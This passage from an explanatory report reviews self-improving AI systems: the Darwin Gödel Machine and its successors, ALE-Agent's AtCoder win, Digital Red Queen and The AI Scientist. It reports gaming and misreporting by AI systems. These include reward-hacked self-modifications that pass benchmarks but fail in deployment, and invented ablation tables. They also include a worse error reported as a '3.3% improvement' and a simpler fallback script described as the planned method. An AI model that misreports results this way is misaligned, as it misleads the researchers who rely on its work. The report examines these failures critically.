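The next step is to find something to fix. In these experiments, a separate LLM, OpenAI's o1, studied the parent's failures, although in outline the parent does this itself. The DGM gave o1 the parent's code, the log of a failed task, the parent's attempted solution, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It then prompted o1 to suggest one improvement that would help on any project, written like a feature request on the code-sharing site GitHub.

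The parent then handles the request like any other programming job, except that it edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

To save money, the DGM tests children in stages. On SWE-bench, the harder of the two benchmarks, a child first tries 10 tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The cycle then starts again.

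Showing o1 the private tests created a risk that answers would leak into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of hard-coded solutions. Most of the edits were general. One let the file tool display selected lines and replace a single piece of text, so the agent no longer had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. Another had the agent attempt a task several times and use an LLM to pick the best solution. A third gave later attempts information about the earlier ones.

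Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

### What 80 rounds achieved

The team ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and people have checked that the problems are solvable. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several languages, including C++, Rust and Java.

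On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, a human-designed system, solved 51.0% of the same tasks, and was the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On 50 Polyglot tasks, with OpenAI's o3-mini powering the agents during testing, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The final scores of three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the search worked more than once.

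Part of the Polyglot gain was specific to the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full benchmark of 225 tasks, the starting agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as before, but the best agent fell to 30.7%. As with ShinkaEvolve's mathematics scaffolds, luck in the search probably explains some of the drop. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated that, with independent measurement errors, a loop that tried 99 changes, none of which helped, would still accept about four on average, and its score would appear to rise by 2.5 standard deviations. The 16.5-point gain on the full benchmark is therefore a better estimate than the 24-point gain on the smaller set. The SWE-bench result may also be somewhat inflated, because it comes from tasks used in the search.

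Moving the finished agents to other LLMs and benchmarks gives a more independent check:

| Where the agent evolved | Where the team tested it | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
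| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well. On Polyglot it came within two points of the agent that had evolved there, which is strong evidence that its gains didn't come from memorized answers. The Polyglot agent gained little with other LLMs. Zhang and colleagues count these results as generalization too, but each gain amounts to about three tasks out of 225. The Polyglot agent's edits may have mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent that evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

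Newer LLMs have far surpassed these scores. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. Before making any edits to itself, the agent solved 68.3% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, well above the DGM's best score after 80 rounds. They also evolved an agent on Polyglot, which solved 96.9% of the full benchmark when run with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores that high leave little room to measure differences between strong agents on Polyglot. The DGM's scores are now useful mainly for comparing versions of the DGM.

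### How much did self-modification add?

The team compared the DGM with three altered versions. In the first, the starting agent made every edit, even to improved agents. The second, a greedy version, kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent, as SICA does. The third had no archive and always built on the latest agent that could still edit code.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
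|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit could damage the agent that had to make all later edits, and the score hardly changed. Giving weaker agents a chance to become parents added about 10 points to the SWE-bench score.

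Self-modification, the feature that makes the DGM recursive, accounts for at most 11 of the 30 points it gained on SWE-bench. When the starting agent made all the edits, instead of edited agents making further ones, the score still rose by 19 points and the run cost less than half as much. The team reported variation between runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, so luck may also explain part of the 11-point difference.

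Another result measures editing skill more directly. In the full DGM, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. This suggests that the evolved agents broke their own code less often. But the agents being edited also differed between the two runs, and some code is easier to change safely.

Chen and colleagues explain that a comparison like this shows whether letting the editor change helps over a whole run, but not whether a later editor is better than an earlier one, because the two work on different code. Comparing the editors themselves requires what they call a swap test, in which the earlier and later editors each start from the same agent with the same budget, and researchers test the resulting agents. They examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which described their own work as recursive self-improvement. Of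 those 90, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four of the 26 had compared earlier and later procedures from identical starting points at a matched budget.

### Does a better coder make a better improver?

In the DGM, an edited agent uses its new tools to make the next edit, but this loop covers only the scaffold. The LLM's weights never change, and the agents can't alter the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents or the procedure that uses o1 to find the next fix. Zhang and colleagues say an agent could in principle rewrite its own training scripts and train a new LLM, but they left this out because it would take more computing and add complexity.

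They also assume, as in the hospital example, that agents that get better at their tasks get better at editing scaffolds. This can be false even for a coding agent, because fixing a bug that somebody has described doesn't require working out which new tool would help the agent most. High scores can also come from reward hacking, and Sakana AI acknowledges seeing self-modifications "that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment".

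Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption that better coding agents produce better descendants. They compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. For the DGM, the correlation was 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For SICA, it was 0.444 and 0.274 respectively. Agents that coded well were therefore only slightly more likely to have good descendants.

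Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead chooses parents by the combined percentage of attempted tasks that an agent and all its descendants have solved. Suppose that every agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30, and its three children solve 20 each. Agent B solves 24, but its children solve 30, 32 and 34. A and its children have solved 37.5% of their tasks, and B and its children 50%, so HGM favours B, although A is the better coder.

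This estimate predicted the success of descendants better, with correlations of 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. Those figures give more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counts equally, the correlation falls to 0.512 on SWE-bench, not far above SICA's 0.444, and rises to 0.873 on Polyglot.

HGM also makes a separate decision about when to create an agent and when to test an existing one, so it can stop testing a poor agent after a few tasks. The team gave each system 800 task attempts and the same starting agent and LLMs:

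| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead over the DGM is about two tasks on each benchmark, which is too small to show that its agents are better. The saving in time is much larger. It comes partly from choosing better parents and partly from starting a new job as soon as one finishes, which keeps processors busy.

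A longer run with 8,000 task attempts raised the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on a related benchmark, leaving out tasks that appear in both. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system using the same LLM. This supports their claim that HGM matches human agent design, at least on this kind of task.

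The team also proves that a perfect version of HGM's measure would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The proof applies to a simplified setting in which finding proofs uses no resources, every edit uses the same amount, and only the final agent's score matters. It justifies the choice of measure but doesn't guarantee that the real system, which only roughly estimates that measure, is optimal.

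Liu and colleagues kept HGM's way of choosing parents but changed the evidence used to make each edit. The DGM and HGM base an edit on one failed task, which makes it hard to tell a recurring weakness from a one-off mistake. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. With 200 task attempts and 24 edits, it raised the score on a 60-task Polyglot set from 50.8% to 93.2%, while HGM reached 77.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that neither search had used, the starting agent scored 16.7% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent scored 26.7%. HGM's agent scored only 13.3%, so its gain on Polyglot did not carry over.

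It is less clear how much each kind of comparison contributes. Without the comparison between agents, the system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below HGM, which uses neither comparison. Adding a useful source of evidence should not make the result worse, so chance probably shifts these scores by at least a few points. Liu and colleagues say cost limited the number of runs.

### Agents that also edit the improvement procedure

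All these systems still search for their next improvement using a procedure written by people. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports the criticism that such systems are rigid where they most need to be flexible.

Jenny Zhang, one of the DGM's lead developers, worked on this with researchers at Meta and elsewhere. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program. The meta agent can also change its own code, including how it looks for improvements.

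For coding, this extra freedom brought no clear advantage. The hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with the DGM's rise from 14.2% to 30.7%. The freedom helped in tasks where getting better at the task does little to improve an agent's ability to edit code. One such task was predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The best hyperagents reached a median accuracy of 71.0% on held-out papers, while the original DGM, whose instructions concern coding, scored 0. After people rewrote those instructions for the new task, the DGM reached 59.0%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

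The most informative experiment asked whether the evolved meta agents were better at improving something new. The researchers took programs that had evolved on paper review and robot training and gave them a different task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and let it produce 50 new versions of the task agent. By transferring the two parts separately, they could see which one helped:

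| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 points |
| Task agent only | 10.0 points |
| Meta agent only | 62.0 points |
| Both | 63.0 points |

The comparison between "neither" and "meta agent only" is close to a swap test, because both start from the same task agent and allow the same number of attempts. It is good evidence that the meta agents had become better at making improvements. Their new code recorded which changes had raised or lowered the score, and stored conclusions and plans. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM showed no such benefit when the researchers moved them to the same task.

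Some of the 62-point gain came from fixing the answer format, because the starting task agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. The advantage of hyperagents from earlier runs shrank with time. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, they reached 64.0% and those starting from scratch reached 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience clearly gave a head start, but the experiment did not show that it improves the final result. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments, the LLM, the tasks, the tests and the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

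Later work has tried to reduce wasted edits. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) adds a model that learns to predict what an edit will do. Over 40 generations of coding agents, the average share of test tasks solved was 29.5% with prediction, compared with 17.0% for ordinary hyperagents (medians across runs). A simpler method may provide much of that benefit, since hyperagents that revised every draft once reached 29.25%. Prediction still helped when both systems revised their drafts, raising the figure to 36.5%.

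*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluator change as well. The search is divided into epochs, and the evaluator can change only between them. Changing the evaluator lets agents improve at writing papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. It also makes progress harder to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that scores from different evaluators are not on the same scale, so rising scores may mean only that later evaluators give higher scores for the same work. Researchers can rule this out for the agents by also scoring their work from every epoch on a separate, fixed test.

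## What do agents learn from their own failures and from opponents?

Two of the lab's six founding projects try to get more from testing than a score on a fixed benchmark. ALE-Agent enters programming contests, writes notes on its attempts, and uses those notes in later attempts. Digital Red Queen evolves programs that fight each other, and each round's winner joins the opponents that the next program must beat.

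### Contests without a known best answer

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, holds the AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC) 10 to 18 times a year. Each contest sets one optimization problem that is too hard to solve exactly, so AtCoder ranks the entries by score. In one 2021 contest, contestants wrote programs to choose 50 of 1,000 food orders and plan the shortest possible route for a driver to collect and deliver them. Each program had 2 seconds per route. A route of length 5,000 earned 16,667 points, and one of length 4,500 earned 18,182. Contestants could keep submitting better programs until the contest ended. Short contests last about four hours and long ones a week or two.

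Many good entries use simulated annealing. The program starts with any valid route and makes small random changes, such as swapping two stops. It keeps changes that shorten the route. Early on, it also keeps some that lengthen it, which helps it escape routes that no single small change can improve. Much of a contestant's skill lies in choosing which changes the program may try and making it fast enough to try millions.

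*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) turns 40 past contests into a benchmark. An agent can test its programs on public cases as often as time allows, but it can submit only one program to the private test that sets its final score. The benchmark converts each result to AtCoder's performance scale, on which the human average is 1,260.

### How ALE-Agent searches

The same team built ALE-Agent for these problems. An LLM first writes several programs from the problem statement, and the agent runs each one on 50 test cases. It picks the most promising program based on how many cases the program handles correctly and how well it scores, then requests 30 revisions of it in parallel. The agent then picks again from all the programs it has not yet revised. The programs form a tree that can grow along several branches at once.

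For each revision, the LLM receives the current program, the best program so far and the test results of both. It also gets one of four pieces of expert advice, chosen at random, such as to look for speed bottlenecks or to design better random changes for simulated annealing. The LLM plans an improvement and has three turns to write the code. The best of the three versions enters the tree.

Imajuku and colleagues tested the parts on ten of the problems, five from short contests and five from long ones. Every version used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

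| Version | Short contests | Long contests | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, revising one program at a time | 1,121 | 1,213 | 1,167 |
| With expert advice and three turns per revision | 1,448 | 1,079 | 1,264 |
| With the tree search as well | 2,285 | 1,474 | 1,879 |

The full agent's average would put it in the top 6.8% of human contestants. The tree search brought most of the gain, but it also made roughly ten times as many LLM calls, so the gain could come from organizing attempts better, making more of them, or both. Each version ran only once. The agent was much weaker on problems from long contests, where it still had only four hours while people had more than a week.

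### Turning failed attempts into notes

The design allowed the prompt to include a summary of recent attempts, but Imajuku and colleagues left it out of the tree-search version because they thought a shared history might push different branches toward the same ideas. That version produced the best result in the table without the summary.

Notes did matter in a simpler experiment, in which an LLM revised one program for four hours. The full conversation would have become too long, so the researchers cleared it before each revision and kept only the LLM's own summary, the best program and the latest one. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight LLM, often failed to write the summary, and on some problems it made little progress in its four hours.

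By December 2025, ALE-Agent took notes in a more developed way. According to Sakana AI, the agent writes several programs at once, summarizes how they did, and uses insights from the summary to write the next ones. In its notes from one contest, about investing in machines, the agent compared the problem to compound interest and wrote that the opening strategy made a large difference to the result, ideas that a score alone would not have given the LLM.

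The ARC-AGI-3 agents that Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* learn in a similar way. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player must work out. The agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and their weights are not trained on the test games. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single one, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting ALE-Agent's results to its notes.

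### From 21st place to first

AtCoder let ALE-Agent compete live under the same rules as people. An early version came 154th in AHC046 in spring 2025. In AHC047, on 18 May 2025, the agent came 21st of about 1,000. According to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, the agent climbed from 82nd place during that contest by giving its simulated annealing more varied changes to try. It also found a quick way to approximate the score, so it could test more changes in the same time.

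The company reported that the agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, repeatedly exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how slow its code was, and kept refining parts of a program that hardly affected the score. The agent also did poorly on problems that did not suit simulated annealing.

On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent won AHC058, a four-hour contest with 804 participants. The task was to write a program that plans 500 steps of investment in a factory by choosing which machines to upgrade and when. Some machines make apples, others make the machines that make apples, and so on up several levels. Investing in the higher levels takes longer to pay off but multiplies the output of the levels below.

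ALE-Agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, and its first submission took first place in the provisional ranking. It then traded the lead with the programmer yosupo, regained first place after about two and a half hours and kept it. Sakana AI calls this the first known win by an AI agent in a major live optimization contest.

ALE-Agent's winning program started with a greedy method, as most contestants' programs probably did. A greedy method builds a plan by repeatedly taking the step that looks best at the time, so it tends to undervalue machines that can't produce anything yet. ALE-Agent's version used a rule it called "virtual power", which values machines that aren't running yet as if they were.

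The program then refined the plan by simulated annealing. The most important decision in the task is which line of machines to invest in. Changing one step at a time rarely switches a plan from one line to another, because the half-changed plans are poor. The organizers expected contestants to compare many overall plans first and then refine the best few. ALE-Agent instead added three kinds of large change to its simulated annealing, each of which rebuilds a big part of the plan with the greedy method. Sakana AI's analysis found that these large changes contributed significantly to the final score.

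Hiroomi Nochide, who set the problem, said nobody had anticipated the idea. But Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, pointed out that yosupo had also used large changes and that ALE-Agent's edge seemed to come from its varied greedy method. Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)* lists 848,373,282 points for ALE-Agent and 847,674,723 for the best human, a difference of 0.08%.

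### What won the contest?

In its announcement of the RSI Lab, Sakana AI claims that ALE-Agent beat the human specialists by learning structured lessons from its failures, "not by burning more inference". Inference is the computing an LLM does when it answers rather than when it trains. The announcement also credits "massive inference-time scaling", and the contest report supports this second description. ALE-Agent made 4,773 LLM calls in four hours, which cost about $1,300 in total, and the company presented the win as evidence for scaling up inference.

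Sakana AI believes the notes played an important role too, but says it doesn't yet know which parts of the design mattered most. It could measure the effect of the notes by running the agent on the same problem with and without them, using the same number of LLM calls. Nochide gives the notes less credit after reading the logs. He had thought the problem would need insight from careful experiments, but he didn't find any there. He saw a vast number of attempts in promising directions, and he thought people still did better on the greedy part.

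Wizwand also lists two later results with the open-weight LLM gpt-oss-120b, which are better evidence that some form of learning from attempts helps on this problem. The best of 25,600 samples scored 772,429,752, far below the top human entries. TTT-Discover, a method that trains the LLM's weights on the problem during the search, scored 848,414,228, slightly above ALE-Agent. But because TTT-Discover learns by changing the weights, its score is little evidence about whether written notes help.

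The rise from 21st to first doesn't measure self-improvement either, because between the two contests people redesigned the agent and replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with two newer LLMs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The problems also differed, and luck matters in any single contest. After the win, ALE-Agent's results over all its contests gave it a virtual rating of 2,592, which would rank 66th among active contestants.

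It is unclear how ALE-Agent has done since, as Sakana AI's index of posts had no report of a later contest by late November 2026. In a survey of contestants, *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート* (2026), AtCoder said that short contests would be for people only and proposed splitting long ones into a human division and a division for people using AI. The proposed rules bar ALE-Agent by name even from the second division, because the contest is meant to test people rather than their skill at building AI systems. AtCoder also worried that results would depend on how much contestants could pay for AI.

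Other AI systems have gone further in these contests. An OpenAI model came second in the heuristic division of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, which invites 12 of the best human contestants. In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat every human contestant on a problem chosen to favour people. Przemysław Dębiak, the 2025 winner, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

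OpenAI's system also won the algorithm division the next day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), an OpenAI researcher described that system as a model with a small scaffold for using more computing power. If the heuristic entry was similar, a strong enough LLM may need little of ALE-Agent's specialized scaffold.

### Programs that fight for memory

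ALE-Agent's rivals affect its rank, but its search only tries to raise a score on fixed test cases. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project of MIT and Sakana AI, instead tests programs against their rivals. It used LLMs to evolve programs for Core War, a game from 1984.

Players of Core War use Redcode, a simple language similar to a processor's instructions, to write short programs called warriors. A simulated computer loads the warriors at random places in one circular memory, which typically has 8,000 cells with one instruction in each. It then runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. The last warrior still running wins.

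The memory does not distinguish code from data, so a warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code and its own. The DAT instruction ends any process that tries to run it. A "bomber" scatters DATs through memory, where its opponent may execute one. A "replicator" copies itself to many places, and a "scanner" looks for its opponent before attacking. A warrior can also split into several threads, and its opponent must then stop all of them.

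Digital Red Queen is named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run just to stay where she is. Biologists use her name for the hypothesis that species must keep adapting to hold their own against other species that are adapting too. Researchers use the term coevolution when species or programs shape each other's evolution.

The search begins with one warrior, written by a person or an LLM. Each round then works as follows:

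1. The search picks a warrior at random from an archive. GPT-4.1 mini, a small LLM from OpenAI, receives its code with a short Redcode manual and an instruction to improve it.
2. The simulator places the new warrior in memory with the winners of all earlier rounds and scores it.
3. The archive is a grid, sorted by how many threads a warrior starts and how much of the memory it uses. The new warrior takes the cell that matches its behaviour if the cell is empty or holds a weaker warrior.
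4. After many repetitions, the best warrior becomes the round's champion. It joins the opponents, and the next round begins.

The score rewards both staying alive and eliminating others. A battle between N warriors is worth N points, spread evenly over time, and the warriors still running at each moment share that moment's points. In a battle between two, a warrior that eliminates its opponent halfway through gets half a point for the first half, when both are alive, and a full point for the second, so it wins 1.5 to 0.5. If both survive to the end, each gets 1 point.

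The grid keeps the search from settling on one kind of warrior too early. A replicator with many threads never competes for a cell with a bomber that has only one thread, so a weak warrior of an unusual kind can survive long enough to lead to a strong one. When the team replaced the grid with a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

### How the warriors did against human designs

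Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds, each evolving a specialist against one fixed opponent. The opponents were 294 warriors written by people. Of these, 283 lost to or tied with at least one specialist. But a typical specialist had learned to exploit one opponent, and it beat or tied only 27.9% of the 294. Warriors that GPT-4.1 mini wrote without a search did far worse, each beating 1.7% on average.

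The team then ran the search over many rounds, starting from each of 96 human warriors, and tested the champions in one-on-one battles against 317 human warriors that the search had not used. The champions' average generality, the share of these warriors that a champion beats or ties, rose over the rounds. One of the strongest warriors, chosen by the team as an example, beat 254 of the 317 and tied another 14.

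Generality rose even when each champion had to beat only the previous one. But with so few opponents, a search can go in circles, producing sets of three champions that beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. The team found 77% fewer of these sets when each new warrior faced up to ten earlier champions instead of one.

These results support the claim that a growing set of opponents produces sturdier warriors. They don't show how much of the gain comes from the variety of opponents, because each round also starts from the earlier champions, so later champions result from a much longer total search. A search of the same total length against one fixed opponent would separate the two effects.

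### What "convergent evolution" means here

In biology, convergent evolution means that separate species evolve similar traits independently, as insects and mammals did with eyes. Kumar and colleagues looked for something similar across their 96 searches. They described each champion by its phenotype, which is the list of its scores against the 317 human warriors, and its genotype, which is an embedding of its source code.

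Over the rounds, searches with different starting points moved toward warriors with similar phenotypes, meaning that they do well and badly against the same opponents, but the warriors' code (their genotype) stayed as varied as before.

The team measures "phenotype" by results against opponents, not by behaviour, so a bomber and a replicator could in principle have the same phenotype and fight quite differently. The convergence is also weak. It does not appear in every search and shows up only when the team combines many of them, and the team estimates that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Sakana AI's launch announcement calls this "a remarkable form of convergent evolution", which overstates the evidence. Champions also changed less from round to round as each search went on, but Kumar and colleagues partly expected that, because one more opponent makes less difference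 to a long list than to a short one.

### A fixed score or a changing set of rivals

A fixed score keeps the same meaning throughout a search, so if ALE-Agent's program scores higher than it did an hour earlier on the same test cases, it has improved on those cases. The score also has no known ceiling, so the agent can keep improving after it has passed every human contestant. But somebody has to write the test, and the test never adapts to the program's weaknesses.

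Rivals supply new tests without further human work. If one champion wins by scanning for its opponents, every later warrior has to survive a scanner. The tests also get harder as the programs improve, which is useful in a self-improving loop that would otherwise outgrow its benchmark. The drawback is that scores from different rounds are not comparable, a problem the Red Queen Gödel Machine also has because its evaluators change. Kumar and colleagues could tell that the warriors were getting better only because they also tested them against a fixed set of human-written warriors.

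A self-improving loop driven by rivals would need a reliable way to decide who wins, as well as a fixed test. In Core War, a simulator settles every battle by rules that people wrote and no warrior can change. Many tasks that matter for building AI have nothing comparable. Kumar and colleagues' results also come from this one game.

The two systems also differ in what they keep from a failure. ALE-Agent's notes go into the next prompt and affect both later programs and later notes. This makes a small closed loop, but it improves only a set of notes about one problem. In Digital Red Queen, the LLM receives a warrior's code but no battle results, and proposes a change. It is no better at this in the last round than in the first, and all the progress is in the archive and the list of champions.

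Neither system changes its LLM's weights, its scaffold or the way anyone trains a model. For ALE-Agent, the most useful next experiment would be to give a fresh copy of the agent the notes from an earlier contest and test whether it needs fewer attempts in a new contest than a copy without them. That would show whether the agent had learned something about solving problems in general or only about the earlier contest's apple machines. In 2025 Sakana AI listed combining ALE-Agent with "an approach where the agent improves itself" as future work.

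## How much of a research paper can The AI Scientist produce alone?

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with researchers in Oxford and British Columbia, writes machine-learning papers, and an LLM reviews them. Most of the lab's other founding projects depend on evaluators such as simulators, but no simulator can settle whether a research paper is correct or worth reading.

### From a code template to a paper

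Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, introduced the first version in August 2024. It needs a template from a person, which is a small working experiment in code, such as a script that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. The system then works through four phases:

1. An LLM proposes changes to the experiment. It writes a plan for each idea and gives it marks for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops ideas that look too much like existing work.
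2. Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on an LLM, edits the template to carry out the plan. If the code crashes or runs too long, Aider receives the error and can try again up to four times. After each experiment it takes notes and plans the next, up to a limit of five.
3. Aider fills in a blank conference paper section by section, using its notes and graphs. It searches for references in up to 20 rounds and then cuts repetition.
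4. An LLM reviews the text under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and recommends acceptance or rejection.

The team ran this process with four LLMs on three templates. One concerned diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Another concerned small language models, and the last concerned "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. Added up over the three templates, the results were:

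| LLM | Ideas | Ideas the LLM judged novel | Finished papers | Mean review score, by template | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 3.4 to 4.1 | $750 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 45 | 2.9 to 3.7 | $900 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 90 | 3.1 to 3.3 | $30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 2.0 to 2.3 | $360 |

Human reviewers give accepted NeurIPS papers an average score of about 6. The best score in these runs was also 6, for a diffusion paper that Claude wrote.

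The team studied another of Claude's diffusion papers closely. The paper proposed a network with two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail. The network cut the error measure by 12.8% on one dataset, but on another the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper reported as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong hardware, and a mistake in the code kept the detail branch from working as described. Lu and colleagues suspected that the paper gave the wrong cause for the gain. The LLM reviewer only partly identified these problems.

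Errors in other runs made the results look better. Some changes to the language model let it see the tokens it was supposed to predict. An early prompt always asked for ablations, tests that remove one component to see how much it matters, and the system sometimes invented a whole table of results. The team compared the system to a novice researcher who can carry out an idea without fully understanding why it works, and advised readers not to take its papers at face value.

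### An outside test

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tried the first version on a topic of their own, energy-efficient recommender systems. They spent about 15 hours writing the template it needed to start, although they had assumed that a prompt would be enough.

The researchers supplied two ideas, and the system added ten more and marked all 12 as novel. One was micro-batching, an established technique. Another was one of the researchers' own two ideas, e-fold cross-validation, which is a way of testing a model with less computation. The database already contained papers on it under that exact name.

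Five of the 12 experiments failed because Aider could not fix its coding errors. The other seven led to papers with a median of five references. Four of these papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper presented a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a gain in energy efficiency, although the program used more memory.

Code that ran could be more misleading than code that crashed. For e-fold cross-validation, the program was meant to compare four settings but used the same one every time. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison. The results made the new method look better than it could possibly be, and nothing in the pipeline caught this.

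Beel and colleagues used one dataset, one template and one LLM, GPT-4o, but their failure rate was not unusual. In the original tests, GPT-4o had completed experiments for only 69 of the 136 ideas it judged novel. The seven papers cost $42 in total and took about 3.5 hours of human work each, not counting installation. Beel and colleagues found this speed remarkable, though they compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

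### A tree of experiments

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which needs no template. The system starts from a broad topic, searches the literature while it forms ideas, and writes its own code from scratch.

The first version built every experiment on the one before, so a poor early choice affected all the later ones. Version 2 arranges its experiments in a tree. Each node contains a plan, a script, its results and graphs, and any error message. The tree grows as follows:

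1. An LLM writes several starting scripts, and the system runs them in parallel for up to an hour each.
2. If a script crashes, the system marks its node as buggy. If it runs, a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, inspects the graphs. A misleading graph or a missing legend also makes the node buggy.
3. The system picks several nodes to continue from. With a set probability it picks a buggy node. Otherwise an LLM chooses the most promising working node, judging by the scores, the course of training and the graphs.
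4. For each chosen node, an LLM writes a new script that either fixes the bug or improves the experiment. The new scripts run in parallel, and the cycle repeats.

The search has four stages, with limits of 21 nodes in the first and 12 in each of the others. The system first gets a basic version to run, then tunes the training settings, carries out the main research plan, and finally runs ablations. After each stage, an LLM chooses the best node as the starting point for the next. The system also repeats the best experiments with different random seeds so that it can report in the paper how much the results vary. Producing a whole paper takes from several hours to about 15 hours.

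The AI Scientist and ALE-Agent both search a tree, but a fixed test scores ALE-Agent's programs, while an LLM chooses which of The AI Scientist's experiments to keep. In The AI Scientist's search, code that runs has an advantage over code that follows the plan. In a project on detecting crop pests, the system wrote a script to train one model on several datasets at once, as planned, but it crashed. The search kept a simpler script that trained a separate model on each dataset, and the paper still described this as "multi-dataset training".

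### Three papers for a workshop

In early 2025 the team tested version 2 on human reviewers at I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop at ICLR, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. The workshop invites papers on negative results and other unexpected failures of deep learning. The organizers of both the conference and the workshop agreed to the experiment.

The researchers made several choices themselves. After the system produced about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme, they changed the prompt to ask for real-world applications and got about 20 more. They picked three of the roughly 40 ideas, ran the full pipeline several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. They did not edit the code, results or text, but for the crop-pest paper they downloaded a dataset by hand and cut it to a tenth of its size because the system had trouble finding such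 data online.

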